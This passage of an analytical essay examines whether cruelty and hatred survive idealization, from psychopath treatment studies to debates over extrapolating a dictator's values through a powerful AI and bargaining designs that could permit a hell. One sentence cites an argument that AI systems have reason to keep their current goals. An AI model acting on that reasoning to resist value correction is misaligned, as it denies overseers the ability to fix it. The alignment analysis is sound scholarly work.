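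Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil (2018) also questioned whether such training works. They combined randomized trials of meditation and found that it increased compassion and empathy but did not reduce aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only when the comparison group did nothing and one of the study's authors had taught the meditation. Teachers who hope for a result may convey that hope to their students, who then give the answers the teachers want. Even if the increase in compassion is real, these trials provide no evidence that people who become more compassionate will stop wishing harm on some others.

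### The programme that made psychopaths more violent

Attempts to change dangerous people have occasionally gone badly wrong. From the late 1960s, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, ran a therapeutic community, in which patients treated each other. They spent up to 80 hours a week in groups, examined each other's feelings and decided who was making progress. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared men who had spent at least two years there with similar offenders who had not taken part. They used hospital and prison files to judge which men were psychopathic. Over about ten years, these shares committed another violent offence:

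| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 77% | 55% |
| Other men | 22% | 39% |

The same programme was associated with less violence among non-psychopaths and more among psychopaths. Harris and Rice suggested that both groups had learned to read other people's feelings and talk about emotions. The non-psychopaths may have used these skills to get on with people, and the psychopaths to manipulate them. In the programme, the psychopaths caused more trouble than other patients but were just as likely to reach positions of trust and to get an early recommendation for release.

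If this explanation is right, these men became more dangerous by learning more about other people, so the first operation could backfire too. Their case is also a reason to be cautious about judging change by what people say, since they had learned to say the right things.

But this programme was highly unusual, and patients could not refuse it. Staff gave some of them LSD and other drugs to break down their defences, and locked small groups naked in a windowless room for days, where they drank liquid food through straws in the wall. Patients had little contact with professionals, and the programme made little effort to change criminal attitudes or teach practical skills. Rice and her colleagues also couldn't assign men to treatment at random, so the treated psychopaths may have been more dangerous in ways their files didn't record. Karen D'Silva, Conor Duggan and Lucy McCarthy (2004) reviewed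 the research on whether treatment makes psychopaths worse and judged it too weak to say.

Later programmes have done better. Michael Caldwell, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2006) studied 141 young offenders in Wisconsin with strong psychopathic features. Some went to a treatment centre that tried to break the cycle in which staff punish boys for defiance and the boys become more defiant. The others received the usual treatment in custody and were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the following two years. In Canada, Mark Olver, Kathy Lewis and Stephen Wong (2013) found that psychopathic men whose risk of violence fell most during treatment were less violent after release. Neither study assigned people at random, but both count against the idea that such people can't change.

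The Canadian treatment concentrates on the habits and attitudes that lead to violence, and isn't expected to make a callous man warm. A man who learns to walk away from fights is safer to live with, but this is closer to Harriet returning the report she wanted to shred than to a change in what he wants. Many of these men may also have hurt people for money or status rather than out of sadism, so they could have become less violent without any change in how much they wanted others to suffer.

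### Hostility that people disown and hostility they live by

Psychiatrists call a feeling or trait ego-dystonic if it seems foreign to the person who has it, and ego-syntonic if it fits how he sees himself. James's bias is ego-dystonic. The salesman's manipulativeness is probably ego-syntonic, and he may consider it a useful skill that he wouldn't want treated.

Like Cohen's Mafioso, some people have second-order desires that would make them crueller if fulfilled. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews, and therefore that Germans should suppress their sympathy for Jews. Himmler would have considered losing that sympathy a moral improvement. Many SS officers may have wished they felt less sympathy too. Correcting their beliefs might have removed this wish, but not if they had come to value hardness for its own sake.

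George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see a change for the better as revealing who someone really is, and that what they count as better depends on their own moral and political values. So when we feel sure that Fred's sympathy is his true self and his hatred is something his upbringing added, we may only be expressing our own dislike of the hatred. Fred's case doesn't rely on that feeling, because he himself hopes to hate no one.

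Most people probably disown some of their hostility and endorse the rest. The woman whose brother was murdered might be ashamed of enjoying a rival's divorce and want to be rid of that feeling, but be proud of her anger at the murderer and see giving it up as a betrayal of her brother. Group hatred can be just as hard to give up if a man's friends, politics and favourite songs all depend on it. None of these surveys asked people with a particular enemy whether they would switch off the wish to see him harmed if doing so took no effort and left them just as safe. That question would test the third operation much better than asking people in general whether they would like to be more compassionate.

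### Those who refuse

The workbook and the meditation courses attracted people who were at least willing to try them. Suppose a hundred people each hate someone, thirty accept a forgiveness workbook, and twenty of those thirty lose their hatred. A trial would show success in two thirds of cases, although eighty of the hundred still hate someone. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only divides the people who have agreed to take part. The seventy who refused may also hate more, or be prouder of their hatred, just as the opponents of immigration who stayed away from the discussions in Turku were more hostile than those who came.

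Some of the seventy might have changed if they had done the exercises. Hudson's participants became less manipulative even when they wanted to become more manipulative, and the boys in Wisconsin had not chosen to be in custody. But making people undergo a treatment only shows whether it can change them, not whether they wanted to change. Gratitude afterwards wouldn't show that either, because a man compelled to forgive his enemy might be grateful, but so might a gentle man trained to hate.

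Their reasons for refusing matter. One man may keep his hatred because he thinks that if he forgave his enemy, he would let him hurt him again. He could be wrong, since people can forgive someone and still protect themselves from that person. If he learned this, he might take the workbook after all. Another man may know that he is safe and hate his enemy because he thinks any decent person would. If he could change himself, he might make sure he never stopped hating him.

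## The dispute over extrapolating a cruel person's values

Someone who would refuse to give up his hatred might be one of the billions of people whose wishes CEV combines, or a ruler who controls a powerful AI by himself. The first case already worried Yudkowsky in 2004. He thought it unlikely that most people lack the wish to be better than they are, because the wish seems to exist in every culture. But he was relying on intuition, and he called this "worthless reasoning". People pass on stories about kindness, and history books seldom record what unkind people were like, so the kindness we hear about might come from a small minority. He asked what would happen if only 20% of humanity turned out kind when extrapolated.

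The other 80% are selfish, so they would not vote to have themselves tortured. But they might approve a rule letting anyone who owns computing power do whatever he likes with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. These voters would lose nothing, and only the kind 20% would object. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV.

Such a rule could pass even if hardly anyone were sadistic. If 79% of people are indifferent to strangers and 1% want to torture them, the indifferent majority can permit the torture. Counting only the people who want to harm others for its own sake would therefore underestimate the danger. Nobody knows whether indifference on that scale would survive idealization. The finding that callous people have no special wish to become compassionate suggests it might, but the people studied had not been idealized.

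### Habryka's defence of Putin's values

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, discusses a ruler who alone controls an AI. He imagines Putin with everything he wants, no rivals to fear, and the freedom to learn any fact and make himself wiser. (Strictly, this would be Putin's extrapolated volition, because "coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's wishes.) Habryka claims that the result would be far better than an empty universe, or one shaped by the values of an animal or a present-day AI left to itself, but not that it would be ideal. He therefore criticizes people who would rather race to build AI before China than slow down and risk an AI that follows Xi Jinping's values.

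Habryka first argues that much of a dictator's cruelty serves to keep him in power. A ruler who depends on a few powerful backers has to pay them off and crush his rivals, whether or not he enjoys it. Habryka guesses that Putin takes no pleasure in faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals, and would stop if he were completely safe.

History could offer a test of this claim, because some rulers have become much more secure than others. Kaj Sotala, replying to Habryka, points out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. Another participant in the discussion looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure and thought that about half ruled fairly well. These are impressions of a few cases, and Stalin may have felt threatened long after he had killed his real rivals. A ruler may also come to enjoy what he first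 did out of necessity, as an interrogator who beats prisoners for information might miss the beatings after he retires.

Habryka also thinks that almost everyone whose mind is intact prefers true beliefs about important matters, because true beliefs are so useful. If so, a ruler who persecutes a minority because he believes they poisoned wells would stop when he learned that they hadn't. The experiments on correcting false beliefs give this some support, but they also found that people who want punishment for its own sake are hard to persuade with facts.

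Habryka then grants that hatred might survive. Suppose Putin hates a man called Bob. Putin could keep Bob on Earth and torture him for ever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies, while the rest of the universe flourished. To outweigh so much good, he would have to create vast numbers of new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks very few people who hate Bob would want that.

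A ruler might also cause suffering without wanting it, like a farmer who only wants meat. Habryka answers that the ideal source of meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing, and that perfectly efficient admirers or enemies would probably not suffer much either. If they did, a ruler who cared even slightly about suffering could choose a different method. This argument is conjecture about minds nobody has built, and it doesn't cover a ruler who likes unspoilt nature and doesn't mind how much the animals in it suffer.

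Habryka accepts that some minds would still want others to suffer however much they reflected, but thinks they are rare. He gives about a 3% chance that Putin actively wants torture for its own sake, and is more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would be good overall. He argues that rulers rise mainly through competence, and that nations exaggerate how wicked enemy leaders are. The claim about exaggeration fits the finding that American partisans greatly overestimate their opponents' support for violence. But his percentages are personal judgements, and an exaggerated story about a ruler can still be partly true.

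### Hell as a picture of justice

Thane Ruthenis, who also replied, doubts that true beliefs would do as much as Habryka hopes. A religious zealot may want sinners to burn in hell because God wills it, and lose that wish if he stops believing in God. But he may have come to want it for its own sake, because he thinks a just world is one in which sinners burn. His wish would then survive the loss of his faith. Someone who hates an ethnic group might similarly prefer that its members exist in pain rather than not exist.

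Ruthenis also thinks that many people enjoy terrorizing others. He adds that a selfish dictator might not bother to fill the universe with happy people, and might instead save most of its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. There would then be about as much terror as flourishing. Habryka replies that most people want children, who will want children of their own, so the population would grow anyway. Ruthenis isn't sure how many people would still want to terrorize others after reflection, but he expects a future under Putin to be worse than extinction.

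Althaus, who distinguished sadists from fanatics, gives Thomas Aquinas as a historical example of a fanatic. Aquinas taught that God lets the saints in heaven see the sufferings of the damned so that the saints enjoy their own happiness more. He thought about ethics more carefully than most people ever will, so even long reflection evidently doesn't always remove the wish for eternal punishment. But he believed that God had ordained this punishment. To test Ruthenis's idea, we would need to know whether Aquinas would have wanted to build a hell himself if he had learned that neither God nor hell existed.

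Althaus asked something close to this in a pilot survey. Of the religious participants, 22% at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. The question didn't rule out God's existence, so some of them may have been thinking of what God would want.

He and his co-authors later ran a larger survey in several countries. For their main result, they counted only people who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" from eleven durations of punishment, and thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. On conservative measures like this, about 10–14% of Americans and 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so the wish for a hell doesn't seem to depend on believing in God, which supports Ruthenis.

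The survey has serious limitations, though. The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the 2,980 participants, mostly for careless or dishonest answers. Before these exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever. After the exclusions, that figure fell to 10%. The main result hardly changed when the researchers put the careless participants back in. But it is easy to agree with a sentence about hell, and the researchers didn't test whether people would change their minds. One reader suggested having an AI gently argue against these respondents' view, which would show much better whether the wish survives even a little reflection.

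### Hatred that protects itself

Habryka expects someone who hates Bob to want to hurt only Bob. Sotala thinks this treats hatred as much calmer than it is. He describes someone who becomes furious whenever they think of Bob, however much Bob is already suffering. If Bob's pain can't increase any further, they can hurt him more only by making copies of him and torturing those too. Each copy relieves their anger only briefly before they need another.

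Habryka replies that this sounds like a compulsion, and that people generally want to be free of compulsions. Sotala agrees that some haters would welcome help. But another might realize that if he stopped hating Bob, Bob would suffer less. Since he wants Bob's suffering more than anything else, he would arrange his reflection to protect his hatred. He would be making no error of logic, because an agent that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it, as Macé and colleagues argued about AI systems.

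Yudkowsky would let people choose which of their desires count. Fred would use this choice to leave out his hatred of Steve, but it would also help Bob's enemy, who would insist on keeping his hatred.

A follow-up to Habryka's post adds that the result may depend on the order of the operations. In its example, Hitler might give up his antisemitism in embarrassment if he first learned what had really caused the troubles he blamed on the Jews. If he first gained the power to change himself, he might make his Nazi ideals permanent so that nothing he learned later could weaken them. Similarly, the man whose barn burned down might make his anger permanent before he hears about the lightning, so that his neighbour could never talk him out of it.

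An idealizer could avoid this by providing the knowledge first. That would work for the man with the barn, but Bob's enemy may already know every relevant fact. Another answer is to extrapolate a person in many orders and compare the results. Yudkowsky calls the variation among these results "spread", and under his rules the AI should be slow to act on a wish with a wide spread. A man who becomes kind in half of his extrapolations and vengeful in the other half would then have little influence on the outcome.

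Nobody has tested whether people would lock in a hatred, because nobody can do that yet. But experimenters could test whether people avoid facts that might weaken their anger. They could repeat the slider experiment and offer the angry partner a free look at the two unfair options the other person had, before he decides on a punishment. If he refuses, he may be protecting his anger, although he might just be impatient.

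### Rulers who never reflect

All these arguments assume that the ruler goes through idealization. In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks that Putin probably wouldn't, even with an obedient superintelligent AI to help him. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler might not listen to advice that implies he is a bad man.

Habryka finds this hard to believe. He argues that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, presumably wants to live for a very long time, and would never choose to become stupider. He thinks Putin would have to make an effort to stay the same for thousands of years. Another participant answers that Putin could become smarter and better informed without ever examining his values. He might even prevent them from changing, since doing so would serve the values he has now.

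In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and others, one co-author notes that a fanatical regime can maintain or even advance its technology while its capacity for moral reflection decays.

Habryka grants that most of the ways Putin could come to control the future would go "much dumber" than his post describes, and says that his argument doesn't apply to them. So Stein-Perlman's objection doesn't refute Habryka's claim about idealized values, but it makes the claim less useful, because how kind a ruler would have become doesn't matter if his AI carries out the wishes he has now.

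### How many people would resist

Althaus expects many sadists and fanatics to resist idealization. Some sadists regard empathy as weakness, though others would gladly lose their sadism. Fanatics follow ideologies that forbid criticism and treat doubt as evil. He worries about both more than about ordinary selfishness, because he thinks a selfish ruler might accept payment to use methods that cause less suffering, whereas someone who wants the suffering itself would be much harder to bargain with.

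Habryka strongly objects that the essay on fanaticism describes fanatics as people who can't be reformed and have no moral uncertainty, then counts hundreds of millions of people as fanatics. He thinks most people who behave fanatically do so because those around them do, and would stop if their neighbours began to object. Defenders of the essay reply that it uses support for ideological violence as a rough proxy for fanaticism, and that a movement can shield its members from objections for a long time.

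The Slovak experiments support Habryka's view on this point, since the adolescents were hostile to Roma mainly when their peers were. But the participants were ordinary teenagers rather than fanatics. Even if Habryka is right about the great majority of fanatics, a few real ones could do enormous damage if they controlled a state.

Participants in the wider argument have offered several guesses about how common dangerous people are:

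| What the guess is about | Guess |
|---|---|
| People with more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure | about 1% |
| The same among people who reach supreme power | about 10% |
| People who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection | under 5% |
| People who would still hurt others for non-strategic reasons when completely secure | 5% to 50% |

The last guess, from the follow-up post, is much higher than the others partly because it covers more people. Someone who wanted only his brother's murderer to suffer might count toward it, even though he wouldn't want suffering on a large scale. None of the guesses is based on a study of what people want after reflection.

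### What one per cent could demand

Even the lowest guess would be too high for some ways of combining people's wishes. Thomas Cederborg showed this for a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates representing different views bargain over what an AI should do. Any bargain needs a baseline, which is what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, the baseline is a lottery that makes one delegate dictator. The lottery looks fair because everyone has the same chance of winning.

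Suppose 99% of people want to create a heaven, and 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Count an empty universe as 0, heaven as 1 and hell as −100, because hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the 99%, the lottery is worth

*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01*

This is worse than nothing, so the 99% should accept almost any deal that avoids the lottery, even one that gives the 1% control of everything, as long as life for the rest is no worse than not existing. The 1% don't have to bluff, because they would create hell if they won. How much they would get depends on the bargaining rules, but the baseline gives the majority almost no protection.

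More generally, if a share *p* of people want a hell that is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h*. If *h* is 100 and one person in a thousand wants such a hell, the lottery is worth 0.899, so the majority should still be willing to give up about a tenth of heaven to avoid the lottery.

The same calculation applies to a single ruler. If he has a 3% chance of creating such a hell and a 97% chance of creating a heaven, his rule is worth 0.97 − (0.03 × 100) = −2.03. Habryka could reply that even a sadistic Putin would probably not torture people on that scale. At a 3% chance of the bad outcome, the total stays positive as long as that outcome is less than about 32 times as bad as the good one is good.

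The arithmetic is certain, but it depends on two uncertain inputs. The first is the share of people who want a hell, an empirical question that nobody has answered. The second is how bad hell is compared with heaven, a question of value that more data wouldn't settle. One person who replied to Habryka would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person suffers torture for as long as physically possible. For him *h* is effectively infinite, and any chance of such a hell is too high. Habryka considers such views confused. He asks whether we would refuse an almost perfect life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. But in that life the pain is brief and rare, and the person who suffers it also gets the benefits, whereas the victim in the paradise gets only the pain.

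### Designs that limit the damage

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection as reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to put CEV into practice.

The simplest fix is to change the baseline so that nothing happens if the talks fail. The lottery's −0.01 becomes 0, and the 99% can reject any deal that is worse than an empty universe. If every deal needs unanimous consent, the 1% could still hold out for a large share of the resources, but they could no longer offer to spare everyone from hell in return.

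Yudkowsky's original rules, which rely on agreement, don't use a lottery either. Strong opposition counts against acting, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. These rules would easily block a hell that 1% want and 99% oppose. But they wouldn't prevent torture if the majority were indifferent to it or vengeful enough to demand it.

Giving everyone a separate share of the universe wouldn't stop torture either, since a sadist could create victims inside his own share. Joe Carlsmith describes a liberal principle that would forbid this. Under it, we should give other people's preferences some weight and let them use their property in ways we find pointless, such as filling their houses with paperclips, but nobody may torture anyone, even in his own backyard. This limit would work no matter how many people wanted a hell, provided the AI enforced it.

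But someone would have to write the limit into the AI, and Yudkowsky refuses to. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights for itself, but that would depend on its kindness, which is in doubt. Instead, he would consider appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers could start again from a different group, such as imaginary people with an initial push toward altruism. He would allow them about three attempts, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

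The judge could also reject a good future by mistake. Yudkowsky expects something about any good future to horrify us, just as marriages between Black and white people would have horrified even most abolitionists in 1800. A judge who believes that murderers deserve to suffer might see a future in which nobody wants to punish them, conclude that something has gone badly wrong, and answer no.
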